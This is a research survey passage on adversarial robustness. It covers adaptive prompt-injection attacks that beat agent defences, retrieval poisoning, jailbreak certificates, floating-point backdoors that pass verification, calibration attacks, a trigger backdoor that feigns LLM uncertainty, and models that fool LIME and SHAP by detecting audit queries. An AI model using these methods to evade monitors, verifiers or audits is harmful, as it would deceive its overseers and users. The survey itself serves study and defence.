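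Their own defence, RETA, trains the model to check whether its next action follows from the user's request. The attacker cannot rewrite that request. None of six adaptive attacks succeeded in more than 7.5 percent of cases. This is promising, but 7.5 percent is 3 of 40 cases, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 2 to 20 percent. The attacks also improve by trial and error, and a person who studied RETA might find a weakness they miss.

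On images, a newer type of defence shows how a standard attack can aim at the wrong target. It gives a classifier with $K$ classes another $K$ "dummy" classes, one for each real class. Training steers attacked pictures of a cat towards "dummy cat", and the program then reports "dummy cat" as "cat". Let $z_i$ be the network's score for class $i$, $y$ the right class and $y+K$ its dummy. AutoAttack, the fixed bundle that RobustBench uses, tries to achieve

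$$z_y<\max_{i\neq y} z_i,$$

and raising the dummy's score is the easiest way to do that. But the program still gives the right answer. To cause a real error, the attacker needs

$$\max(z_y,z_{y+K})<\max_{i\notin\{y,\,y+K\}} z_i.$$

*Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduces an attack that lowers the scores of the real class and its dummy together. On CIFAR-10, a leading defence of this type had an accuracy of 58.61 percent under AutoAttack and 29.52 percent under the new attack. AutoAttack's definition of success did not fit the defence. Its search was not at fault, so running it for longer would probably not have closed the gap.

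Mohanty and colleagues defeated their own three-layer filter for retrieved documents by using knowledge of its design. The first layer screens documents, the second ranks them by trust, and the third compares answers from three companies' language models. The adaptive attacker kept the false claims and changed only how the documents presented them. All 500 altered documents they tested got past the first layer. Once past it, the attack succeeded slightly more often than against a system with no defence, where the success rate was about 56 percent.

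The other two layers failed because they depended on the same poisoned documents. All three companies' models used these documents, so they tended to give the same wrong answer. Agreement reached 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1 while the attack succeeded almost every time. The models were therefore not independent checks, and a user who took their agreement as a sign of reliability would have trusted the wrong answer more.

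### Whether the adaptive attacker is realistic

Attackers can often beat these defences without knowing how they work, although secrecy helps somewhat. The defence MELON runs an agent twice, the second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same action both times. On the model Llama-3.3-70B, an attacker who knew nothing about the defence succeeded on 76 percent of tasks, and one who knew the full design succeeded on 95 percent. Competitors in Nasr's contest did not know which defences they faced, or whether there were any, and they still beat every challenge. Critics can object that these studies give attackers more knowledge than real ones have, but computer-security researchers usually assume that the attacker knows how a defence works, since designs leak and anybody can study a product that is on sale.

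Assuming that attackers get feedback may be less realistic than assuming that they know the defence. The rewriting attack had access to the agent's response to each attempt and, when there was a filter, to the filter's confidence score. Someone who plants an instruction on a web page may never learn how another person's agent responded to it. They can practise on their own copy if the agent is a public product, but this is much harder if it is a bank's internal system. A success rate measured with full feedback therefore probably overstates the risk that outsiders pose to an internal system like this.

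Athalye and colleagues also argue that limiting the attacker's computing time is not meaningful. They say a defence that takes ten seconds to beat is no more robust than one that takes one second. Nasr's team likewise assume ample computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence works, not how much computation it takes to beat. They accept that a defence can be secure because breaking it would take more computation than anyone has, as with good encryption, but not because it takes a day on a cluster of ordinary graphics processors.

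This is a sensible standard for a claim that a defence stops attacks. A company deciding what to install also cares about how much effort an attack takes, because one that takes a day for each victim threatens fewer people than one that takes a second. In these experiments, the attacks mostly took little effort. Successful rewriting attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro took a median of 13 attempts with no defence and 46 with PIGuard. The highest median in the study was 110, for GPT-5 Mini with MELON.

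Results also vary with the attacker's skill. Nasr and colleagues tested human attackers and the automated rewriting attack on 29 combinations of task, model and defence. At least one person succeeded on every combination, while the rewriting attack succeeded on 69 percent. But many people tried each combination, and the rewriting attack had only one run. Three people attempted all 29 combinations. The best of them succeeded on 75 percent, and the other two did worse than the rewriting attack.

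Individual submissions usually failed. With Prompt Sandwiching on GPT-5 Mini, only 0.2 to 0.3 percent succeeded, under contest rules that required the agent to complete the user's task as well as the attacker's. A rate that low may reassure a company that expects a few clumsy attempts, but if each attempt had an independent 0.3 percent chance, a thousand attempts would have about a 95 percent chance of producing at least one success. The rate per submission also depends on who takes part, which makes it a poor measure of a defence. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8 percent of submissions succeeded without Spotlighting and 43.7 percent with it, and the defence is unlikely to have made attacks that much easier.

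A defence that fails in the worst case can still be worth having. Spotlighting reduced the success rate of adaptive attacks on GPT-5 Mini from 75 to 47 percent, although it made almost no difference on Gemini. Nasr's team recommend filters as one part of a larger defence, because they are easy to add and block some unsophisticated attacks. Fixed tests are also useful, because many attackers will copy published attacks instead of inventing new ones. A system that fails against those attacks is certainly vulnerable, but passing is much weaker evidence that a system is secure.

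A defence's protection against attacks has to be weighed against the ordinary work it prevents. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74 percent of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks without a defence, but only 39 percent with PIGuard, the filter that best resisted adaptive attacks on that model.

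## What a mathematical robustness certificate guarantees, and where it fails

A robustness certificate is a proof that a model's prediction cannot change when its input changes within a stated range. Unlike a test, which covers only the attacks that somebody tried, the proof covers every change in that range, including those from attacks nobody has invented yet.

The linear classifier from the section on held-out tests has a very short robustness proof. The classifier gave an image of 10,000 pixels a score of 3, and each weight was 0.01 or −0.01. If an attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.02, the score can fall by at most $10{,}000\times0.02\times0.01=2$. The score therefore stays above zero, so the answer cannot change. The same argument works for any limit below 0.03.

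Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and with a certificate for the stated range. *LiST* (2026) points out that certificates and attacks together bracket the worst-case accuracy:

$$\text{certified accuracy}\le\text{worst-case accuracy}\le\text{accuracy under attack}.$$

This holds only if all three figures refer to the same model and the same range of changes.

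### Proofs about the network itself

Many networks consist of units that pass on positive numbers (the unit is "on") and replace negative ones with zero (the unit is "off"). As long as the same units stay on, the network is linear, and a proof like the one above works. But changing the input can switch units on or off, and an exact verifier has to account for every combination that the permitted changes could produce. If those changes can switch fifty units, there are up to $2^{50}$ combinations, or about a thousand trillion.

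Exact verifiers use general-purpose solvers or split the problem into easier parts (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025, *No Soundness in the Real World*). The problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. In 2019, exact methods could handle networks of up to about 100,000 units.

Conservative methods are faster but sometimes fail to certify a safe input. For example, interval bound propagation calculates the lowest and highest value each unit could take, layer by layer. It can overestimate the effect of a change because it ignores how the units' values depend on each other. If two units both equal $x$, which lies between −1 and 1, their difference is always zero, but interval arithmetic gives a range of −2 to 2.

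Developers can also design a network so that its scores cannot change quickly. If a score changes by at most $K$ when the input moves by a distance of 1, a score of 3 cannot reach zero until the input has moved by at least $3/K$. Distance here is Euclidean, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. The bounds for separate layers multiply, so $K$ can become too large to be useful in an ordinary deep network. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, built networks of up to two billion parameters in which no layer increases distances.

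### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing, which the section on poisoned data described as a defence against some backdoors, treats the network as a black box. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the largest range that the method can guarantee when nothing else is known about the network. The user adds Gaussian noise to copies of the input $x$ and takes the most common answer of the network $f$, which gives the smoothed classifier

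$$g(x)=\arg\max_c \Pr[f(x+\eta)=c],$$

where $c$ is a class and $\eta$ is the noise, which has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ in each input value. The answer $g(x)$ cannot change as long as the input moves by a Euclidean distance of less than

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

Here $p_A$ is the probability that the network assigns a noisy copy to the most common class, or a lower bound on that probability, and $p_B$ is the probability of the runner-up class, or an upper bound on it. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the point below which that share of the standard normal distribution lies. For example, 99 percent of the distribution lies below 2.326, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)=2.326$, and by symmetry $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)=-2.326$.

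With $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.99$ and $p_B=0.01$, the radius is

$$R=0.25\times(2.326+2.326)\approx1.16.$$

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the attacker spreads a change of length 1.16 evenly over them, each value moves by $1.16/\sqrt{150{,}528}\approx0.003$ on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than one of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. A radius of 1.16 also covers changing one value from 0 to 1, or a hundred values by about 0.116 each.

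The proof works because the noisy copies of an image form a cloud around it, and the clouds before and after a change overlap. The overlap depends on how long the change is compared with $\sigma$. In this example, a change of length 0.1 leaves the two clouds with about 92 percent of their probability in common, while a change as long as the radius leaves them with only about a quarter. Cohen and colleagues worked out which network would lose the most votes when the cloud moves by a distance $d$. Even that network still gives the top class a share of

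$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ turns a position on the curve back into a probability. In the example, a change of length 1 cuts the top class from 99 to at least 63 percent of the votes. Its guaranteed share falls to one half at a length of 1.16, which is the radius.

Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a large network, so the user estimates it from samples. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the top class and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on its probability. They allowed a 0.1 percent chance that the procedure would return too large a radius. Certifying one photograph took 110 seconds on a graphics card of the time. An attacker who can repeatedly request certificates, each with fresh noise, gets another chance at that 0.1 percent error with every request.

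The certificate applies to the ideal smoothed classifier, but the version in daily use takes far fewer samples and gives no answer when the vote is close. An attacker who stays within the radius can't change the ideal answer but can sometimes make the vote close enough to stop the system from answering. This could matter if a car needs to read a sign without delay.

### How much researchers can certify

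The table compares certified accuracies with the RobustBench leaderboard's best accuracies under attack. "Length" is the Euclidean length of the whole change, and "each value" limits how much each colour value may change.

| Image set | Evidence | Permitted change | Ordinary accuracy | Certified or attacked accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Certificate, LipNeXt | Length 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
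| CIFAR-10 | Certificate, LipNeXt | Length 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Attack, RobustBench | Each value 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | Certificate, LipNeXt | Length 36/255 | 63.6% | 55.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Attack, RobustBench | Each value 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet | Certificate, LipNeXt | Length 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | Certificate, LipNeXt | Length 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
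| ImageNet | Certificate, smoothing (2019) | Length 1 | 57% | 37% |
| ImageNet | Attack, RobustBench | Each value 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% |

The 81.7 percent for CIFAR-10 doesn't mean that the certified network is more robust than the leaderboard's best, because the two results cover different ranges of changes. The leaderboard allows an attacker to move each of an image's 3,072 values by up to 8/255. Moving them all that far gives a change of length 1.74, about twelve times the certified 36/255. The certified range also includes some changes outside the leaderboard's limit, such as moving a single value by 36/255.

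*Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) lists results for 17 networks trained with an interval method called CROWN-IBP for changes of 8/255 per value on CIFAR-10. The best had a certified accuracy of 29.2 percent, while Madry's 2017 network scores 44.04 percent under attack over the same range. Some of this gap probably comes from safe images that the method cannot certify, and some from the accuracy a network loses when developers train it to be easy to verify.

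On ImageNet, the 2019 smoothing result is still well above LipNeXt's at length 1. But the smoothing result comes from only 500 images, and each certificate has up to a 0.1 percent chance of being wrong. Hu and colleagues consider even that chance unacceptable where security depends on the guarantee. LipNeXt's certificates don't require sampling noisy copies.

### A stable answer can be wrong

A certificate guarantees that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. A program that labels every picture "cat" would earn a certificate of unlimited radius for each one. Certified accuracy excludes wrong predictions, but researchers can measure it only because they know the right labels of their test images. A user in practice does not know them. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that users may mistake certificates for a sign that nobody has tampered with the input.

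Suppose a user receives a possibly altered image with a certified radius of 0.5. If the attacker's change was smaller than 0.5, the original image lies within the radius and would have received the same label, so the attack didn't change the label, though the label may still be wrong. If the change was larger, the certificate doesn't cover the original image. The user can't tell which case applies because they don't have the original.

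Ghiasi and colleagues exploited this with an attack that makes numerically large changes that people hardly notice. It mostly lightens or darkens smooth areas of a picture while keeping the colours balanced, and it searches for an altered picture deep inside the region of a wrong class. The network then gives nearly all the noisy copies the wrong label, and that label receives a mathematically valid certificate. In one case, a smoothed classifier labelled a black swan as a hook with high confidence.

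On CIFAR-10, these false answers had larger average radii than the answers for unaltered images at every noise level tested. At $\sigma=0.5$, the average was 0.65 for attacked images and 0.47 for unaltered ones. A user who trusted images with larger radii would therefore have trusted the attacked ones more. Ghiasi and colleagues claim the same for ImageNet, but their figures support this only at the lowest noise level, where the averages were 0.31 and 0.30. At $\sigma=0.5$, they were 0.38 for attacked images and 0.61 for unaltered ones. They tried only a few of the possible wrong classes on ImageNet to save computation, so a fuller search might have found larger radii.

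The attack also worked against CROWN-IBP. With a range of 8/255 per value, the small networks gave certified but wrong labels to an average of 33 percent of attacked images, and certified correct labels to only 28 percent of natural ones.

Certificates can help an attacker who wants to make the smallest possible change. A certificate shows that no change smaller than $R$ will work, so the attacker can skip those changes. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen et al., 2023) reports that an attack using this information reduced the median size of the change by more than 10 percent. The paper therefore recommends showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

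Other attacks fall outside the certified range. Rotating a photograph slightly can change most of its pixels by more than any certificate covers, and so can graffiti on a stop sign. *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) defends certificates as a minimal requirement, since a model that fails under tiny changes is unlikely to be safe under larger ones. It also argues that certificates end the cycle of attack and defence within the range they cover. Both points are reasonable, but neither justifies treating a certificate as proof that an input is genuine.

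### When the computer does not follow the proof

Most of these proofs assume exact real numbers, but computers usually round to a fixed precision. In single precision, $2^{24}+1-2^{24}$ comes out as 0 instead of 1, because that format cannot represent $2^{24}+1$. The order of operations also matters, since subtracting first and then adding 1 gives the right result. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) showed that attackers can systematically use such errors to find inputs for which a verifier's guarantee is false.

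Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, tested this on ordinary handwritten digits. They altered each digit just enough to change a network's answer, then used a verifier to check whether any change of that size could change the answer. For one normally trained network, the verifier wrongly certified 1,531 of 9,671 digits, or 15.8 percent. A similar attack on randomised smoothing succeeded up to 21.1 percent of the time, although the procedure's stated failure rate was 0.1 percent.

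These rates overstate the practical danger because the team measured the size of the changes with the same imprecise arithmetic. In separate tests on linear classifiers, measuring the size with guaranteed bounds reduced the highest success rate from 23.24 to 0.16 percent. The violations can also be tiny, sometimes in the 13th decimal place. But subtracting a small safety margin from every radius does not always work, because rounding errors can add up to large amounts. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, built a case in which smoothing certified a radius of 1.26 although an adversarial example lay at a distance of 0.8. Their corrected method runs at about the same speed on ordinary image files and produced similar certificates for the classifiers they tested.

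Jin's team recommend interval arithmetic that allows for rounding, which stopped all their attacks on randomly generated linear classifiers. But Szász and colleagues prove that a verifier can correctly bound the exact result and still be wrong about the network in use, which may perform its sums in a different order or at a different precision. A malicious developer could use a sum like the one above as a switch, so that the network behaves normally during verification but swaps its classes on the customer's hardware, without a trigger in the input. Every verifier Szász's team tested missed such backdoors. The attacker must control how the network is built and know where it will run, so the attack threatens people who buy models more than those who train their own.

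### Certificates for language models

Text has no direct equivalent of a small change to every pixel, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. SmoothLLM, an early defence with a certificate against jailbreaks, randomly alters characters in $N$ copies of a prompt and goes with the majority of the results. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives the probability that the defence holds as

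$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\alpha^t(1-\alpha)^{N-t},$$

where $\alpha$ is the chance that one altered copy fails to jailbreak the model. With ten copies and $\alpha=0.8$, the defence holds 99.4 percent of the time. With $\alpha=0.4$, it holds only 37 percent of the time, because most copies still carry a working attack.

To calculate $\alpha$, the certificate assumes that a jailbreak always fails once at least $k$ of its characters have changed. An image certificate needs no such assumption, because the user measures the votes on the input that arrived. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that the assumption rarely holds, since attack success declines gradually as more characters change. The paper instead assumes that attacks fail with at least a certain probability, which it estimates from known attacks. This is more realistic, but an adaptive attacker could look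 for a prompt that survives the changes more often than the known attacks do.

Other certificates assume a limit on how many tokens the attacker can change. Suppose a defence keeps a random 20 of a prompt's 200 tokens and deletes the rest. If the attacker has changed 5 tokens, 59 percent of such samples contain none of the changed tokens, so a majority vote over the samples can still be safe. That share falls below 1 percent if the attacker has changed 40.

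*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses random deletion in this way but protects the fixed parts of the prompt. In tests on Llama-3, the success rate of gradient-based attacks fell from 84.2 to 1.2 percent, while the model kept 94.1 percent of its usefulness on harmless requests. The 1.2 percent was measured on particular attacks and is not a certified limit on all attacks. An attacker who rewords the whole request changes most of its tokens, which puts it outside the certified range. Rewriting was among the most effective methods against the twelve defences in the previous section.

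*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) extends the idea to conversations of several turns. Each of these certificates also requires a definition of which replies count as harmful. If a program classifies the replies and fails to flag a dangerous one, the certificate can be valid for an answer the developer wanted to prevent.

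## How attacks falsify confidence scores and explanations

When deciding whether to trust a particular answer, users often look at the model's confidence score or its explanation. An attacker can falsify both, sometimes without changing the answer.

### Calibration

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the actual frequency of being right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 80 percent confidence, about 80 percent of them are correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Testers sort a model's answers into groups by confidence, find the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each group, and average the gaps, with larger groups counting for more:

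$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{n_m}{n}\,|a_m-c_m|.$$

Here $n_m$ of the $n$ answers fall in group $m$, where the accuracy is $a_m$ and the average confidence $c_m$.

Suppose a classifier labels 100 medical scans. It labels 60 with 95 percent confidence and gets 57 right, so its confidence matches its accuracy. It labels the other 40 with 70 percent confidence and gets 24 right, or 60 percent, so its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 0.10. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by each group's share of the scans, or $0.6\times0+0.4\times0.10=0.04$.

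Now an attacker alters the scans so that every label stays the same, but the confidence becomes 55 percent on the 81 right answers and 99 percent on the 19 wrong ones. Accuracy is still 81 percent, but the ECE rises to $0.81\times0.45+0.19\times0.99\approx0.55$. If the clinic asks a doctor to check every answer below 90 percent confidence, the doctor will check all the right answers and none of the wrong ones.

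A low expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't guarantee that confidence scores are useful. A classifier that was right on 81 percent of scans and reported 81 percent confidence on every scan would have an ECE of zero, but its scores wouldn't help anyone find its mistakes.

### Changing the confidence but not the answer

Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, altered images to shift a classifier's confidence without changing the label it predicts. One version of the attack needs only the classifier's outputs. It tries a small change to the image, keeps the change if the confidence moves in the intended direction and the label stays the same, and repeats. The table gives results for ResNet-50, a common image network, on CIFAR-100 and on German traffic signs.

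| Attack | CIFAR-100: average confidence | CIFAR-100: ECE | Traffic signs: average confidence | Traffic signs: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.6% | 0.052 | 98.0% | 0.019 |
| Lower all confidence | 46.5% | 0.540 | 59.1% | 0.396 |
| Raise all confidence | 99.6% | 0.124 | 99.8% | 0.029 |
| Lower it on right answers, raise it on wrong ones | 50.2% | 0.606 | 59.7% | 0.419 |

Accuracy stayed at 88.1 percent on CIFAR-100 and 97.2 percent on the traffic signs. The last attack needed a median of about 42 queries per image on CIFAR-100 and 102 on the signs. In theory, it could raise the ECE to a maximum of $1-q/K$, where $q$ is the accuracy and $K$ the number of classes, which is 0.99 for CIFAR-100. The attacks did not reach that maximum because the team capped the number of tries.

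Raising a model's confidence in all its answers barely changes the expected calibration error (ECE) of an accurate model, because most of those answers deserve high confidence. It can even lower the ECE if the model was underconfident. A second network, a vision transformer, had 93.5 percent accuracy on CIFAR-100 but only 88.2 percent average confidence. The attack raised its average confidence to 97.4 percent, and its ECE fell from 0.064 to 0.043. Someone monitoring only the ECE would have concluded that the model had improved, although the attack had targeted its wrong answers too.

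Lowering a model's confidence takes fewer queries than raising it. For CIFAR-100 images that ResNet-50 classified with about 90 percent confidence, lowering the score by ten points took an average of 8.5 queries, while raising it by up to ten points took 36.5. An attacker can raise confidence so that a wrong answer skips human review, or lower it so that reviewers get more right answers than they can handle.

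Attacks on confidence scores can also be harder to detect than ordinary attacks. On CIFAR-100, one detector classified 98 percent of images correctly when the attack was an ordinary query-based one. Its accuracy fell to 65.5 percent when the same method was used to lower confidence, and to 50.5 percent, hardly better than guessing, when it was used to raise confidence. The detector was 90 percent accurate against attacks that used the network's gradients to raise confidence.

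Recalibration gives little protection. Temperature scaling, a standard method that adjusts all confidence scores by one factor, reduced ResNet-50's expected calibration error (ECE) on CIFAR-100 to 0.034, but the attack raised it to 0.643. Obadinma and colleagues designed a defence that raises low scores, on the assumption that an accurate classifier should usually be confident. It held the ECE under attack to 0.218, but the same adjustment would be harmful in a model that is often wrong. Three leading models from RobustBench had similar ECEs under attack, between 0.209 and 0.248, but they were already poorly calibrated without an attack, at 0.137 to 0.190.

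A robustness certificate for a model's predicted label doesn't protect its confidence score. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (2024) gives the example of a lender whose model has certified predictions of which customers will default. An attacker can still distort the model's confidence, and if the lender monitors calibration, the poor readings may force it to take the model out of service. The paper therefore studies certificates for calibration.

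### Confidence in language models

A language model assigns a probability to each option in a multiple-choice question, and users can treat nearly equal probabilities as a sign that the model is uncertain. In *Uncertainty is Fragile*, Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024) planted a backdoor that makes a model appear uncertain when the prompt contains a trigger. They fine-tuned four open models on 2,000 questions, half of them containing a trigger. On the questions with a trigger, the training pushed the probabilities towards equality while keeping the model's original answer slightly more probable than the others. One trigger was a short string, another only replaced "Answer:" with "The answer is", and a third rewrote the prompt in Shakespearean English.

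When the string was the trigger, the attack succeeded on 100 percent of test questions in three models and 97.2 percent in the fourth, while accuracy on questions without the trigger hardly changed. Zeng and colleagues counted any rise in uncertainty as a success, so these rates do not measure the size of the rise. The backdoor was less reliable outside its training material. On medical exam questions, it succeeded 57.2 percent of the time in Mistral-7B, but much more often in the other three models. Further training on clean data left the success rate in Mistral-7B at 100 percent, while removing the smallest 20 percent of the model's weights reduced the rate to 76.8 percent.

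This backdoor only makes people doubt answers that may be right. One that made wrong answers look certain would probably be more dangerous in a hospital.

Many commercial models don't provide their probabilities, so users ask the model to state its confidence in words or as a percentage. In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) tried to lower this stated confidence by altering the questions. One attack replaced words with synonyms, swapped neighbouring words or deleted some. It reduced average stated confidence by 7.6 percentage points across two models, three sets of questions and four ways of asking for confidence. It also changed about 42 percent of the answers that had been right, so it affected accuracy as well as confidence.

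Attacks may be more worrying when they change a model's answers but hardly move its confidence. When GPT-3.5 gave only an answer and a confidence percentage on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the attack changed 21.6 percent of its right answers, but its average stated confidence fell only from 94.1 to 93.4 percent. Some of the edits may have changed what a question meant, so a new answer could be reasonable. Even so, a user watching the confidence figure would have had almost no warning that the answers were unstable.

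### Conformal prediction under attack

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers that is guaranteed to contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90 percent. The user first runs the model on labelled examples kept out of training and finds a probability cutoff that about 90 percent of the right answers reach. Suppose the cutoff is 0.15. If the model gives a new patient probabilities of 0.60 for pneumonia, 0.25 for bronchitis, 0.10 for tuberculosis and 0.05 for cancer, the set is pneumonia and bronchitis. The guarantee holds for any model, however poor, as long as the new case and the earlier examples are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The rate is an average over cases and isn't guaranteed for each patient.

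An attacker breaks exchangeability by altering the new case but not the earlier examples. Suppose the patient has bronchitis, and a small change to the scan lowers the probability of bronchitis to 0.12 and raises the probability of pneumonia to 0.73. The set then contains only pneumonia. It omits the correct diagnosis and looks more certain than before, because a smaller set normally means less doubt.

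Robust versions lower the cutoff to allow for the worst permitted change. If no attack can move a probability by more than 0.13, as in this example, a cutoff of 0.02 restores the 90 percent promise. All four diseases then enter the set, even for an unaltered scan, so the doctor learns nothing from the set. In 2024, Yan, Romano and Weng corrected a flaw in the guarantee of an earlier robust method based on randomised smoothing, and reported that the corrected method also returned every possible class on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Their own methods made the sets up to about 4, 5 and 17 times smaller, respectively.

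### Explanations that hide the real reasons

An explanation is supposed to let users judge an answer by its reasons, not only by how often the system is right. LIME and SHAP are two popular tools for explaining a model without examining its internals. LIME makes many altered copies of one input, records the model's answers, and fits a simple formula that shows which features mattered. SHAP takes the difference between the model's prediction for an input and its average prediction, and divides that difference among the features, usually by swapping in values from other records. Both tools therefore query the model with artificial inputs, many of which look unlike real data, such as a loan record for a 19-year-old with thirty years of employment.

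Dylan Slack and colleagues exploited this in 2020. They trained a detector to tell real records from the tools' artificial ones, and combined two models:

$$e(x)=\begin{cases}f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks real,}\\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The attack combined a model that discriminated by race or sex with one that used a harmless feature. The discriminatory model made the decisions about real people, while the explanation tools, LIME and SHAP, mostly received the harmless model's outputs and attributed the decisions to the harmless feature. In tests on data about criminal defendants, crime rates and loan applicants, the attack fooled LIME more easily than SHAP.

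In 2021, Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja strengthened the defence by making the artificial inputs more realistic and therefore harder for the detector to recognise. In 2022, Gabriel Laberge and colleagues described an improved attack on SHAP that does not change the model. SHAP compares each prediction with the predictions for a background sample of other records, and whoever supplies the sample can choose records that make race or sex appear less important.

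Neither trick changes how the model treats real people. An auditor can compare the outcomes of similar applicants of different races without an explanation tool, but this requires access to real decisions, not just the company's explanations.

Explanations are also a poor way to notice an attack on confidence scores. Obadinma and colleagues used Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that most influenced a network's decision. They applied it to images where their attack had shifted the network's confidence by at least ten points. In the examples they show, the highlighted areas hardly changed.

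### How people respond to persuasive wrong answers

A language model's fluent explanation may persuade people whether or not its answer is right. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) tested this on 205 people from a US university and the online labour market Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each participant saw an AI's answers to 40 questions, ten right and thirty wrong, with an explanation for each. The study used explanations written by Llama-3.3-70B that varied in reasoning, evidence, tone and layout, and excluded the least convincing ones beforehand. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said what they based the rating on.

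Participants said they had relied on the explanation in about 65 percent of the ratings. In those ratings, their trust averaged 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Both averages are close to the middle of the scale, so participants trusted even the right answers only moderately.

The near-tie doesn't hold for the experiment as a whole. When participants relied on their own knowledge, wrong answers averaged 4.47 and right ones 5.76. Across all ratings, wrong answers scored about 0.37 points lower. Participants gave their reason after reading the answer, so someone who spotted a mistake may have credited their own knowledge and not been counted in the 65 percent. Every answer also came with an explanation, so we can't tell from this experiment how much participants would have trusted a wrong answer without one.

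The kind of question made a large difference:

| Questions | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions, all subjects | 3.69 | 4.98 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 |

In medicine and business, participants trusted wrong answers more than right ones. On hard questions of all kinds, they rated their trust in wrong answers 0.20 points higher. Fan and colleagues suggest that people defer to the AI when they can't check an answer, and that citations and statistics can make explanations in factual fields seem authoritative. The two most persuasive styles both combined such evidence with a neutral tone. Flattery and sympathy were generally less persuasive. The participants were not professionals, so doctors might do better on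 the medical questions.

### When errors cost the attacker trust

In an earlier paper, *Position: Human Factors Reshape Adversarial Analysis in Human-AI Decision-Making Systems* (2025), the same three researchers argued that attacks on human users tend to be self-limiting, because people who see an AI make obvious mistakes stop relying on it, and further attacks then have no effect. For example, a driver may not notice that someone has altered a stop sign, but will notice the car speeding up at a junction and brake.

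They illustrate this with a simulation, which they did not test on people. After each task, the user's reliance on the AI becomes a weighted average of its old value and the latest experience. With the simulation's weights, and leaving other influences aside, a bad experience worth 0.2 moves reliance from 0.8 to

$$0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2=0.68.$$

This is below the threshold of 0.7, so the user decides the next task alone. One good experience worth 0.9 would bring reliance back to about 0.72. Over ten tasks, two attacks did more damage than any larger number when the AI was normally right 80 percent of the time and the person 90 percent. The two attacks worked best at the beginning and the end, because the AI's correct answers in between restored the user's reliance. So even here, the user's loss of trust only limits how often an attacker can strike.

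The simulation assumes that an attack gives the user a bad experience, but many participants in the 2026 experiment apparently did not notice the errors. Whether one answer was right barely affected participants' trust in the next, and trust fell by only about 0.2 points over the 40 questions, even though three-quarters of the answers were wrong. Trust fell sharply after long runs of answers that a participant had rated 3 or lower, from about 4.1 after one such answer to nearly 2.0 after ten. The researchers treat these low ratings as detected attacks. But people who give low ratings to everything will produce most of the long runs, so this pattern overstates how much detection reduces trust.

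The 2025 argument therefore applies where users soon notice mistakes and can connect them to the AI, as in driving or on easy questions. The 2026 result applies where users can't check the answer and don't find out later whether it was right. Many decisions are like this. For instance, a bank that rejects a loan applicant on an AI's advice never learns whether that person would have repaid.

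## What a track record shows when attackers choose the inputs

People who can't check a system's answers one by one can still ask how well it has done so far. Suppose a system has gone through $n$ uses without a failure. If it fails with probability $p$ each time, and the uses are independent, the chance of such a clean run is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95 percent upper bound on $p$ is the value that brings this chance down to 5 percent:

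$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\quad\text{so}\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Ten thousand uses without a failure therefore suggest a failure rate of at most 0.03 percent, or about one in 3,300.

A short record supports much less. ELF OpenGo, a program that plays the board game Go, won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, point out that this supports only a win rate above 83 percent against such players. (The formula above would give 85 percent. They use a stricter interval, which allows for error in both directions.)

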